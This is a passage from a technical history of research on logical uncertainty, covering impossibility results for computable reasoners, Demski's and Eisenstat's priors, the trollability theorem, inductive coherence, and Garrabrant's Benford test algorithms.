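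One sentence can combine all these cases. Let H be the claim that not-G holds in its version for every threshold below 100%. H is also a true Pi-2 sentence. It implies every version of not-G, so her probability for H gets arbitrarily close to 0, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Commenters on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, a post written after the workshop, quote Sawin's result in this stronger form, with a probability of exactly 0. Because H is true, a probability of 0 violates even the weaker version of non-dogmatism.

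H is a claim about the reasoner's own probabilities. Under the implication rule, if the probability of H goes to 0, so must the probability of anything that implies H. That includes every true theory strong enough to prove H, whatever else the theory is about. The failure therefore isn't confined to sentences about the reasoner herself, where it might be tolerable.

The situation is worse if her probability for every sentence has to settle, as computable approximation requires. Suppose a lamp goes on when her probability for a sentence D rises above 2/3 and goes off when it falls below 1/3. Let D be "From some day on, the lamp stays off." If her probability for D settles, the lamp can switch only finitely many times, so it eventually stays off or stays on.

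Suppose the lamp is off for good after day 500. Then "The lamp is off on every day after day 500" is a true Pi-1 sentence, so she becomes certain of it and therefore of D, and the lamp goes on. Suppose instead that the lamp is on for good after day 500. She becomes certain of that too, and it implies not-D, so her probability for D falls to 0 and the lamp goes off. Both cases are contradictory, so no such reasoner exists. Computable approximation and limit coherence are therefore together incompatible with Gaifman inductivity, even when it is restricted to Pi-1 sentences. The proof does not use non-dogmatism.

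### A distribution that no program can approximate

The commenters also wondered whether the theorem was already in Gaifman and Snir (1982), which studied probabilities over rich formal languages and used them to make sense of notions such as a random sequence. A reply to *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* gives a good reason to doubt this. The probabilities in the 1982 paper are 1 for every true arithmetical sentence and 0 for every false one, so by Tarski's theorem they cannot be defined in arithmetic, whereas Sawin's result is about probabilities that a program can approximate.

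Hutter and colleagues took up Gaifman and Snir's ideas and kept Gaifman's condition. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* is about software that has to reason from uncertain knowledge, and its desiderata include confirming universal hypotheses. The paper proves that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that holds in some structure where every object has a name if and only if the prior satisfies both Gaifman's condition and the weaker form of non-dogmatism. This is a strong argument for keeping Gaifman's condition for anyone who wants to learn general laws from instances.

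Their proof that such a prior exists is simple. They list all the sentences that are true in some structure where every object has a name, and choose one such structure for each sentence. The structure for sentence number i gets the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. The probability of φ is the total weight of the chosen structures in which φ is true. Every sentence on the list gets a probability above 0 from its own structure. Gaifman's condition holds because every object in these structures has a name, so a universal claim can fail only at a named object. But nobody could carry out this construction, since no program can work out which sentences belong on the list.

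Once a reasoner with this prior accepts the basic axioms of arithmetic, the Tarski argument implies that she has no doubts left about arithmetic. She can still be unsure about matters the axioms don't cover, such as whether the nth raven she meets will be black. The prior therefore describes how someone who already knew all the truths of arithmetic should learn from experience. That may be a useful ideal, but it doesn't help with logical uncertainty.

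Some critics object to countable additivity, the usual probability axiom for infinitely many cases, because real experience is always finite. Hutter and colleagues reply that it is usually easier to get results about the limit first and sharpen them later, and that the axiom can guide the search for good finite priors. This reply is reasonable for many problems but weaker here, because no computable sequence of priors converges to the ideal on all sentences, so at best one could hope to approximate it on some of them.

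### What to give up

| Give up | Keep | Lose | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable approximation | Coherence, Gaifman inductivity, weaker non-dogmatism | Any program that converges to the probabilities, and all doubt about arithmetic | Hutter and colleagues |
| Gaifman inductivity | Computable approximation, limit coherence, non-dogmatism | Certainty about some true universal claims, even after all their instances | Garrabrant and colleagues |
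| Non-dogmatism and settled beliefs | A program that comes to believe all true Pi-1 sentences, and the rules for implication and negation | Fair treatment of some true Pi-2 sentences, whose probabilities keep returning close to 0 | Sawin and Demski proved the cost |
| Limit coherence | A program with settled beliefs, including certainty about all true Pi-1 sentences | Basic logical relations between beliefs | Demski considered weakening it |

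A toy reasoner shows that the last option is possible. She gives each Pi-1 sentence probability 1 until she finds a counterexample, and gives its negation the remaining probability. She gives every other sentence 1/2 until she finds a proof or a disproof. In the lamp example, she would be certain that the lamp is off on every day after day 500, but would give only 1/2 to "from some day on, the lamp stays off".

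Demski had a more serious reason to consider weakening coherence. The Dutch book argument assumes that bets pay off, but a bet on a sentence that nobody ever settles may never pay off. A reasoner might therefore decline both sides of such a bet, which is a reason to doubt the negation rule. But dropping the rule does not solve the problem. The argument about G uses the rule only in its last step, and before that step the reasoner is already returning to 99% confidence in a false sentence.

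Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman inductivity. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, found that it was also coherent and non-dogmatic, and concluded that it could not be Gaifman inductive. Even in the limit, logical inductors therefore assign probabilities below 1 to universal claims that are true but unprovable. Garrabrant and colleagues defend computability by arguing that an uncomputable method has no hope of being practical.

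A reasoner with coherent, computably approximable beliefs must also end up giving some true Pi-1 sentences probabilities as close to 0 as one likes. If the highest minimum probability for all true Pi-1 sentences were 10%, some true Pi-1 sentence A would have a probability of at most 10.5%. For any other true Pi-1 sentence B, "A and B" is also equivalent to a true Pi-1 sentence, so it would have a probability of at least 10%. Her probability for B given A would therefore be at least 10/10.5, or about 95%. The lamp argument works as well with 95% as with certainty, so her probabilities given A would lead to the same contradiction. The same reasoning excludes any other minimum above 0.

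Whether this counts against such a reasoner depends on what she is reasoning about. If she knows only the axioms, she cannot rule out the strange structures with extra objects, and some doubt about an unprovable universal claim is appropriate. If she means the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, a claim that holds for each of them is true, and doubting it after confirming every instance looks like a mistake. First-order axioms cannot distinguish the ordinary numbers from the strange structures, but most mathematicians would probably say they mean the ordinary numbers.

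The theorems do not show which desideratum should be dropped, which true Pi-1 sentences a computable reasoner will underrate, or whether any of those sentences would interest a mathematician. Provable universal claims cause no difficulty, because coherence in the limit gives them probability 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, these results still allow a computable, coherent and non-dogmatic reasoner to converge to 99.9% on it.

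## Weakening coherence to a condition on the limit

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) had already shown that a program can approach coherent, non-dogmatic probabilities, which met the demands that Garrabrant and colleagues chose to keep. Demski started from a problem with Solomonoff's universal predictor. If we number all sentences, write a 1 for each true one and a 0 for each false one, and have the predictor guess the missing bits, it would still give some probability to not-A after learning A, because it has no information that the bits stand for sentences. Demski therefore built the logic into the process that generates the hypotheses.

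### A theory drawn sentence by sentence

The Demski prior is defined by a process of drawing sentences at random, favoring shorter ones, and keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. For any sentence φ, the process eventually keeps either φ or not-φ, and P(φ) is the probability that it keeps φ.

Take two sentences, A and B, and an axiom that A implies B. Suppose the grammar produces only A, not-A, B and not-B, each with probability 1/4. The first sentence kept then settles most of the theory:

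| First sentence kept | Consequence | Chance that A ends up in the theory | Chance that B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B follows | 1 | 1 |
| not-A | B is still open | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | A is still open | 1/2 | 1 |
| not-B | A is now excluded | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the rows gives P(A) = 3/8 and P(B) = 5/8, so B is at least as probable as A, as coherence requires. In general, a theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences, so the process never discards it and eventually draws it, which gives it probability 1. If A implies B and A is already in the theory, then not-B can't enter, so B eventually does.

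No program can run this process exactly, because there is no general test for consistency. Demski's approximation spends a limited time looking for a contradiction and, if it finds one, removes the latest sentence. When φ or not-φ appears, the program records which one appeared, discards the theory and starts another with a slightly longer time limit. Its estimate of P(φ) is the proportion of these theories that contained φ.

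Suppose "A implies B" is a theorem with a long proof rather than an axiom, and the program finishes the first thousand theories before the time limit is long enough for it to find that proof. About half of these theories contain A, since the program treats A and B as unrelated. Later theories contain A three-eighths of the time, and after another million the overall proportion is about 0.3751. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so the effect of early mistakes on the proportion always shrinks toward zero, but nobody can tell from the tally how many mistakes it still includes.

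The program treats a theorem like any other uncertain sentence until it finds a proof. Demski expected its estimate for a universal claim to rise as it confirmed more instances, even if the claim's proof was too long to find. He could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

### Garrabrant's abandoned proposal

In 2013 Garrabrant was working on a different process, which repeatedly finds a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and adjusts the probabilities so that they do. He conjectured that the process converges to the distribution described in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*. A Bayes score rewards a reasoner for the probability she gave to the truth about each sentence. The proposed distribution is the one whose lowest score, across all the consistent ways the truth could turn out, is as high as possible.

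For example, suppose exactly one of three claims is true. A reasoner's score can be the product of the probabilities she gave to the truth about each claim (the usual version is the logarithm of this product). If she gives each claim 1/2, she scores 1/8, or 0.125, whichever claim is true. If she gives each 1/3, she scores 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. The second assignment, which is coherent, scores higher in every case. The post proves that, in general, probabilities are coherent exactly when no rival assignment beats them by some fixed margin in every case.

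Garrabrant described the idea to Demski in December 2013. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own prior, and Garrabrant later agreed, adding that Demski's version was better. They still spent some months trying to prove the conjecture. They dropped the proposal sometime before August 2014 because they noticed that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B.

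This is strange, since learning that A implies B should, if anything, raise B's probability. A small example shows how a worst-case score can lower it. Take 99 claims, and let B be the claim that none of them is true. Suppose the score counts only these hundred sentences, with equal weight. The best worst-case assignment gives each of them 1/2, which amounts to an even chance that all 99 claims are true or none is. Now let A be "at least two of the 99 are true", and suppose the reasoner learns that A implies B. A and B can't both hold, so A must be false, and exactly one of the hundred sentences is true. The best worst-case assignment now gives each of them, including B, 1/100 instead of 1/2.

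Conditioning on "A implies B" with Bayes' theorem never lowers the probability of B. The implication is true whenever B is true, so the probability of B given the implication is P(B) divided by P(A implies B), which can't be less than P(B). In the example, conditioning would have raised the probability of B to 100%.

### How a troll can steer a Bayesian

Bayesian updating has its own difficulty, which is that learning that A implies B can lower the probability of A. If A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2, the implication rules out one of four equally likely combinations, and the probability of A falls to 1/3. This is often reasonable. Banach and Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, and a mathematician who finds this incredible may come to doubt the axiom. But Demski's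 *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone could use this effect to push a belief as far as they like while presenting only true theorems.

The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, assumes a reasoner whose probabilities are computable and follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". She gives every theorem a probability above 0 and updates by Bayes' theorem whenever she sees a proof. Let x be any sentence she is unsure about.

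The troll first looks for a theorem t that the reasoner considers no more than 50% likely if x is true. Such a theorem always exists. If the reasoner gave every theorem a probability above 50% given x, she would give every refutable sentence a probability below 50%, and a program could use her probabilities to tell theorems from refutable sentences. No program can do that, for the same reason that no program can compute coherent probabilities.

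The troll then shows her a proof of "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x. It removes none of the cases where x is false, so the odds of x fall by at least half. Starting from 50%, one proof takes x to 33% or lower, and ten take it below 0.1%. To push x up, the troll does the same to not-x.

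Updating on "t has a proof" instead of on t doesn't help much, since a similar argument works with slightly different conditions on x. For some sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, a troll can keep the probability swinging between near 0 and near 1 forever. The troll can also mislead the reasoner about sentences that she will later prove or refute, so the problem matters even to someone who doesn't care about beliefs on undecidable sentences. Demski worried more that a reasoner would troll herself by finding proofs in an unlucky order than that a malicious stranger would troll her.

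The theorem does not apply to Demski's 2012 approximation, which converges without conditioning on proofs. It builds each theory from scratch, with more time to find contradictions. Rebuilding gives different results from conditioning even in the small example with A and B, where conditioning on "A implies B" lowers the probability of A to 1/3 and rebuilding the theory lowers it to 3/8. A Bayesian would like each change of belief to be one she would have endorsed beforehand, but restarting with a longer search doesn't guarantee that.

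### What Eisenstat's prior gives up

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that resists the troll and allows Bayesian updating, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Like the Demski prior, it draws random sentences, but it tests them only for propositional consistency, so it rules out only contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". For example, it rules out "A and B" together with "not A". If a long proof shows that B implies not-A, A and B still pass together until someone announces that theorem. A truth table settles each test in finite time. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out that a program can therefore compute Eisenstat's probabilities to any chosen accuracy, whereas it can only approach those of the Demski prior in the limit.

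Eisenstat also reads the random sequence as the order in which the reasoner hears about theorems. If the seventh proof to arrive is of t, the reasoner updates on "the seventh sentence in the sequence is t". Let μ(S) be the chance of getting S in a single draw. As long as S is undecided, it could be the next sentence the reasoner hears, so its probability never drops below μ(S). Not-S could also come next, so the probability of S never rises above 1 − μ(not-S). If μ(S) and μ(not-S) are both 1%, the probability of S stays between 1% and 99% until S is decided, whatever else is proved.

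Eisenstat drops the assumption that the reasoner updates only on a theorem's content (or on the fact that it has a proof). The troll's method works because "x implies t" is true whenever x is false, so learning it takes no probability from those cases. But even when x is false, "x implies t" is unlikely to be the seventh theorem the reasoner hears, so hearing it seventh takes probability from those cases too.

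Her beliefs also converge, and the limit depends on which sentences she eventually hears, not on their order. For any sentence x, some finite collection of sentences is so large that she is almost certain to draw x or not-x before anything outside it. After some day, she has heard every relation within the collection that she will ever hear. A later theorem connecting x to a sentence outside the collection hardly changes her belief in x, because she expects to hear about x itself first. If she eventually hears every theorem of Peano Arithmetic, the limit is coherent.

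The drawback is that Eisenstat's reasoner has a false picture of where her theorems come from. If a visitor to a ball pit has good reason to think it holds many red balls, but someone hands him only blue ones, he should start to suspect that they aren't being chosen at random. Eisenstat's reasoner keeps expecting random draws from the same distribution. In the discussion under *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, one commenter calls this way of evading trolls "a bit cheaty". Another objects that the bounds protect very few sentences. Since the chances μ(S) add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a chance of 1% or more, so a troll may still be able to move all the others between 1% and 99%. Convergence means that such swings eventually die out, but that could take arbitrarily long.

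### Why a coherent limit is not enough

The crude reasoner gives every sentence probability 0 until she proves it. She satisfies the requirement on theorems but predicts nothing. Her limit isn't fully coherent, but a reasoner with a fully coherent limit can be just as useless. For example, replacing all the answers of Demski's program with 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days leaves its coherent limit unchanged.

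Garrabrant and colleagues considered requiring a reasoner to be certain, on day n, of every theorem with a proof of length n or less. This requirement has the same weakness as Hacking's proposal, since it lets the reasoner say anything about a long computation until she has run it.

Garrabrant responded by following a list of sentences instead of a single one, and asking about a new sentence each day. He set this as a goal in July 2015 but had no algorithm that met it. That August, Garrabrant (2015) published a first definition, called "uniform coherence", in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. He replaced it a couple of weeks later with a more general one, which the 2016 paper calls inductive coherence.

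A list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is quickly computable if some program writes it out in order and reaches φₙ within a number of steps polynomial in n. Let Pₙ be the reasoner's probabilities on day n. She is inductively coherent if, for all quickly computable lists:

- Pₙ(a fixed contradiction) goes to 0;
- Pₙ(φₙ) converges, whenever each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁;
- Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) goes to 1, whenever it is provable for each n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

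The crude reasoner fails this test. Let φₙ be the claim that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some enormous bound, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ symbols. Each φₙ is a theorem, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs and a machine could check them all. The sentences themselves are short and easy to write down. If the bound grows fast enough, however, their proofs are always beyond the reach of her search on day n, so she gives φₙ probability 0 on day n, for every n. She does eventually give each of these sentences probability 1, which is all that limit coherence asks. Inductive coherence asks for more. Put φₙ together with two contradictions and exactly one of the three is true, so the third condition requires Pₙ(φₙ) to go to 1. (She may remain unsure that there is no contradiction of any length at all, as any reasoner without Gaifman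 inductivity may.)

The third condition covers most of the patterns one would want her to notice. MIRI gives the example of the claims that a program outputs an odd number and that it outputs an even number. Exactly one of "odd", "even" and "neither" is true of each program, so on a list of ever slower programs, her probabilities for odd and even must come to add up to at most 1, long before she can run the programs. The condition also covers equivalent claims. If φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent, then exactly one of φₙ and not-φₙ is true, and exactly one of ψₙ and not-φₙ is true. The probabilities in each pair must therefore come to add up to nearly 1, so φₙ and ψₙ must have nearly the same probability.

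The second condition applies to lists in which at most one sentence can be true, such as "the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is the nth even number above 2". The probability that one of the first n sentences is true must converge as n grows, so the amount the nth sentence adds to it must shrink to 0.

Ordinary limit coherence follows as well. A list that repeats the same sentence every day is quickly computable, so the three conditions apply to single sentences too.

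Inductive coherence is still a condition on a limit. A reasoner who assigns probability 0 to everything for 10¹⁰⁰ days and then behaves well satisfies it. It does guarantee that a reasoner eventually keeps up with any pattern that a fast program can list, even if the proofs grow much faster than the list. She may also need exponential time or more to compute her probabilities for a single day.

### Sampling programs instead of sentences

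A later part of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* recounts that the algorithm that meets the definition came from a change Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant had made to the Demski prior the year before. The modified prior draws random programs instead of random sentences. It reads each program's output as a possibly infinite list of sentences and accepts the list only if all of it is consistent with the theory so far. Fallenstein showed that this prior meets Garrabrant's goal a couple of months after Garrabrant set it. The post with the original proof, also in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, credits the result primarily to Fallenstein.

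The change helps because one draw can now bring in a whole pattern of sentences. Suppose a 30-bit program outputs an endless list of theorems. Each draw picks it with probability at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. The approximation makes 2ⁿ draws on day n, so by day 40 it should have drawn the program about a thousand times. Under the original prior, the later and longer sentences on the list would each have to be drawn separately.

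The process can draw the program and still reject its list if the list conflicts with something accepted earlier. But the list contains only theorems, so anything that conflicts with it is inconsistent with the axioms and will be thrown out once the search is long enough to find the contradiction. The probability that φₙ is in the theory on day n therefore goes to 1.

The same idea gives the third condition. A short program can list the theorems "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true", and the process almost certainly accepts that list. By day n it has also almost certainly drawn each of the three sentences and its negation. An extra rule in the consistency check rejects a set of sentences if adding either φ or not-φ would lead to a contradiction within the time limit. The theory therefore ends up containing exactly one sentence from each pair of a sentence and its negation, and so exactly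 one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ.

The algorithm is far from practical. In Garrabrant's first write-up, the search for contradictions on day t runs for a number of steps equal to an exponential tower of t twos, which is 65,536 on day 4 and a number with 19,729 digits on day 5. The 2016 paper uses smaller bounds, but its consistency check branches so heavily that the algorithm still serves only to prove that the definition can be met.

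Demski conjectured in 2012 that, when predicting a sequence of bits, his original prior would need at most a constant multiple of the evidence needed by a close relative of Solomonoff's predictor. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the modified prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method on such problems, even though it samples programs and so might be expected to do at least as well as the original. The post's proof sketch has an acknowledged gap at the end.

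Inductive coherence also does little to constrain the probabilities for the remote digit of pi. For ever more distant digits, the probabilities of the ten possible values must sum to 1 in the limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect each probability to approach 1/10.

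## The Benford test

A separate line of work began in August 2014, when Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to talk about logical uncertainty and discussed giving probability 1/10 to the claim that some very late digit of pi is a 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed a more specific problem to a small research group in Los Angeles, which was to decide what probability a fast program should give to the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1".

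### First digits of enormous numbers

In arrow notation, one arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑k is 3 to the power of k, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, define 3↑ⁿ1 as 3 and 3↑ⁿk as 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)). With one arrow, 3↑3 is 27. With two, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The definition determines the first digit of that number, but Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know it.

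Benford's law gives a good guess. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. For the powers of 3 this is a theorem. The logarithm of 3ᵏ is k × 0.4771…, and the first digit depends only on the part after the decimal point. The digit is 1 when that part is below log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103. As k grows, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of them fall below log₁₀(2). Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1, starting with 19,683 and 177,147.

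Every number 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3, so log₁₀(2) looks like the only reasonable answer for someone who can't compute the first digit. But the theorem is about the powers of 3 as a whole, and the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are a very sparse subset of them. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, a later conference version, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) concede that they are assuming this subset obeys Benford's law too. They don't think much depends on the assumption, because any other sequence that grows fast enough and obeys the law would work as well.

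The earliest written version of the test, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used Ackermann numbers, which also grow extremely fast. Some of them are powers of 10, which always begin with a 1, so a good program had to recognize them as exceptions. Garrabrant switched to powers of 3 to avoid these exceptions.

All the sentences of set theory are numbered φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Given a number N, an algorithm M must output a probability for φ_N within a time limit that depends on N. M passes the Benford test if the probabilities it assigns to the first-digit sentences converge to log₁₀(2) as n grows.

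This convergence differs from that of the Demski prior, because each sentence gets one answer and the convergence occurs along a list of ever harder sentences, whereas Demski's program keeps revising its answer to the same sentence. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, Garrabrant complains that a common approach to logical uncertainty is to "change the question" by assuming logical omniscience and assigning probabilities only to independent sentences.

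### When a frequency is the right probability

A program that answers 0.30103 to every question, even questions about the digits of pi, passes the Benford test without learning anything. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an algorithm that passes "in a natural way", so they needed a test with many different right answers, none of which the programmer could hard-code.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* distinguishes an easier, "weak" test, in which the algorithm may know in advance that only the first-digit sentences will count. It also describes a failed attempt to pass the full test with an algorithm modelled on Solomonoff's predictor. Garrabrant included this attempt only because he found its failure surprising and instructive.

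A general test has to specify when the frequency of true claims on a list is the right probability for each claim, because it isn't always. Suppose 30% of the claims on a list are true, but all the claims in even positions are false and 60% of those in odd positions are true. Then 30% is the wrong probability for every claim, even though it is the correct frequency for the whole list. The definition of an irreducible pattern rules out such lists.

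A set S of sentence numbers is an irreducible pattern with probability p if some program can tell within T(N) steps whether N belongs to S, if the axioms prove or refute every sentence in S, and if no quick program can pick out a part of S where the frequency of true sentences stays away from p. To make the last condition exact, let W be any program, k(W) its length in bits, and r(m, W) the proportion of provable sentences among the first m members of S that W accepts in time. There must be a single constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up (as long as W accepts at least m members),

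|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

The left side is the distance between the frequency in W's selection and p. The right side includes √m because chance fluctuations in an average shrink at a rate of about 1/√m, so a sample a hundred times larger fluctuates a tenth as much. The factor √(log log m) grows very slowly, from about 1.5 at ten thousand to 1.6 at a million. It is needed because the inequality has to hold for every m at once, and the frequency of heads has endless chances to stray from p as the flips continue. A classical theorem, the law of the iterated logarithm, shows that a real coin's fluctuations are this large, so a bound that shrank any faster would exclude real coins.

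The factor k(W) allows larger deviations for longer programs. There are so many of these programs that some will select an unrepresentative set by chance, and a long enough program could contain a list of true sentences. The constant c allows for unusual runs at the start.

With c = 1 and a ten-bit program, the permitted distance is about 0.15 after ten thousand sentences and 0.016 after a million. In the example with odd and even positions, a short program can select the odd positions, where the frequency stays at 60% instead of 30%. That gap eventually exceeds the permitted distance for any constant c, so the list isn't irreducible.

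Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent coin flips decided which sentences in S were provable, S would almost surely be irreducible, so the definition does not exclude genuinely random patterns. They admit tailoring the definition to their needs. The established theory of algorithmic randomness offers alternative definitions, but it mostly allows tests with unlimited running time and focuses on fair coins.

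An algorithm passes the generalized Benford test if its answers converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p, even though it isn't told which sentences form a pattern. If the first-digit sentences are an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀(2), which Garrabrant and colleagues conjecture but do not prove, then any algorithm that passes the general test also passes the original one. The time limit T(N) can be as large as 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k, because 3↑ⁿ3 eventually outgrows every such limit.

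### Searching for a reference class

Garrabrant's group searched for about six months without finding an algorithm that passed the test. He found one in March 2015 but thought it was ugly. It estimates the probability of a sentence by finding a group of similar sentences, called a reference class, and using the fraction of them that are true.

To assess φ_N, the algorithm tries each of the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It considers pairs of programs that are shorter than log N bits and accept N within the time limit. In each pair, one program, X, defines a candidate reference class for φ_N. The other, Y, defines a test set, which is another group containing φ_N where the probability being tried must also hold.

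For each pair, the algorithm goes in order through the sentences that both programs accept and searches for a proof or disproof of each. It stops at the first sentence it can't settle in time. If it has settled Q sentences by then, and a proportion F of them were true, the pair gives the candidate probability P a score, where K is the length of a program:

B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) )

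A lower score is better. The first part of the score penalizes reference classes with long descriptions, and the second measures the distance between P and the observed frequency, in units of the allowance from the definition of an irreducible pattern. For each test set, the algorithm finds the lowest score that any reference class gets. P's overall score is the highest of these, and the algorithm outputs the P with the lowest overall score.

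In a toy case with just two programs, a two-bit program accepts every sentence on the list and a four-bit program accepts only the claims about first digits. The algorithm has settled 4,000,000 sentences, half of them true. First-digit claims make up 1,000,000 of the 4,000,000, and 301,000 of those claims were true. The new sentence is another first-digit claim.

| Candidate P | Lowest score when the test set is all sentences | Lowest score when the test set is the first-digit claims | Result |
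|---|---|---|---|
| 0.301 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 30.5 | 15.3 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.7 | 30.7 |

The candidate 0.5 does perfectly when the test set is all sentences, since half of them are true, but it does badly on the first-digit claims with either reference class. The candidate 0.301 does well in both columns. One can object that half of all sentences are true, but restricting the reference class to first-digit claims meets this objection and takes only four bits to specify.

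The algorithm returns about 0.288 instead of 0.301 because all the values from about 0.288 to 0.314 tie at a score of 4, and it keeps the first one it finds, which is the lowest. With a hundred times as many settled sentences, the range would start at about 0.2996. Real programs are far longer than four bits and would need far more cases.

The proof that the algorithm passes has the same two halves as the table. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognizes S. If P is close to p, the algorithm can answer every test set with Z as the reference class, and the definition of an irreducible pattern keeps all those scores below some fixed number C for every N. If P is not close to p, the test set Z gives it a high score. Any reference class longer than C bits scores above C because of its length. There are only finitely many shorter ones, and each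 overlaps with S in a set where the frequency is near p, so the distance from P does not shrink while √Q keeps growing. Once N is large enough, only values of P near p can score below C.

The algorithm's running time is of order T(N)·N⁴·log T(N). The four factors of N come from about N candidate probabilities, up to N programs in each of the two roles, and up to N sentences to check for every combination. Each check simulates a program for up to T(N) steps, which takes a little more than T(N) time. Even for the thousandth sentence, this means up to a trillion simulations. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to optimize the algorithm and claim only that it shows the test can be passed.

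*Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* (Kosoy, 2015) appeared within a week of Garrabrant's write-up. It translates irreducible patterns into complexity theory and proves that a class of predictors from Kosoy's own work passes the corresponding test. This second result makes it less likely that the test depends on peculiarities of Garrabrant's construction.

### Two questions the algorithm left open

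The algorithm gives only one answer for each sentence, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for its probability for a single sentence ψ to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues define this by adding double negations to ψ, which produces a list of equivalent sentences: ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on. The algorithm's probability for ψ settles if its answers along this list converge. If ψ is a theorem, the list is an irreducible pattern with probability 1 and the answers converge to 1, while if ψ is refutable they converge to 0.

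If ψ is undecidable, the answers may never converge. The algorithm can't settle even the first sentence on the list, so the list provides no frequency. The estimates come instead from broader classes that contain each sentence, and the classes used may change as N grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ended by asking whether one algorithm can pass the generalized Benford test and also converge on every sentence, and whether its limits can also form a coherent assignment of probabilities. An algorithm that met all these conditions would combine the test with what the Demski prior already achieves. Garrabrant reworked the two algorithms to fit one framework and made the combination his next goal. He hoped that no algorithm as makeshift as his first could achieve both. Inductive coherence was one step towards the combination, from the side of logic.

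Part of the statistical difficulty came from the rule that the search stops at the first unsettled sentence. If the true sentences of some kind usually have short proofs and the false ones have long disproofs, an algorithm that skipped the unsettled sentences and counted the rest would find mostly true ones, and its frequency would be too high. Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents this, but a single undecidable sentence then ends the count permanently. According to *Benford test with gaps*, all the methods known at that point relied on the rule, and it seemed to make coherence harder to achieve.

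*Benford test with gaps* proposes a test that the rule can't handle. Sentences now behave as if they were randomly true with probability p, false with probability q and undecidable otherwise. The algorithm's answers have to approach the interval from p to 1 − q. If a third of the sentences are true, a third false and a third undecidable, any answers between 1/3 and 2/3 will do.

That seems lax, since half of the decidable sentences are true, but no algorithm can always satisfy the stricter demand that its answers converge to 1/2. Suppose one could, and that we change the environment so that the nth sentence, if it would have been undecidable, becomes true once the algorithm has given n answers below 3/5. If the algorithm gives only finitely many such answers, only finitely many sentences change, so its answers must converge to 1/2, which would put infinitely many of them below 3/5. The algorithm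 must therefore give infinitely many such answers. Then all the undecidable sentences become true and two-thirds of the list is true, so the answers should converge to 2/3, which is impossible when infinitely many of them are below 3/5.

### Forecasters that may abstain

In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm for the original test at a seminar in Berkeley. It replaces the search over pairs of programs with what computer scientists call sleeping experts. An expert is any program that makes forecasts, and it sleeps when it declines to make one. The overall forecast is a weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts.

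Once the outcome is known, the standard form of the method multiplies each waking expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, then divides it by the probability that the average gave. Sleeping experts keep their weights. Suppose a generalist is always awake and assigns 50% to every claim, while a specialist wakes only for first-digit claims and assigns them 30%, and the two start with equal weights. After a hundred first-digit claims, thirty of them true, the specialist's weight is about 3,700 times the generalist's, and the average is almost exactly 30%. The specialist sleeps on all other subjects, so it doesn't affect the average there.

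An irreducible pattern thus corresponds to an expert that wakes only on S and always predicts p. Garrabrant also noticed that an expert with access to the overall average doesn't strictly need to sleep. If it predicts the average, its weight is multiplied by 1 and so doesn't change.

A month later he set a stronger test, which this algorithm failed. He thought the test would push the algorithm closer to a coherent limit. The stronger test was probably the one with gaps, though MIRI names a different post, *The Entangled Benford Test*, as groundwork for the next paper. He solved the stronger test in January 2016 using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose, and they began to write up the result.

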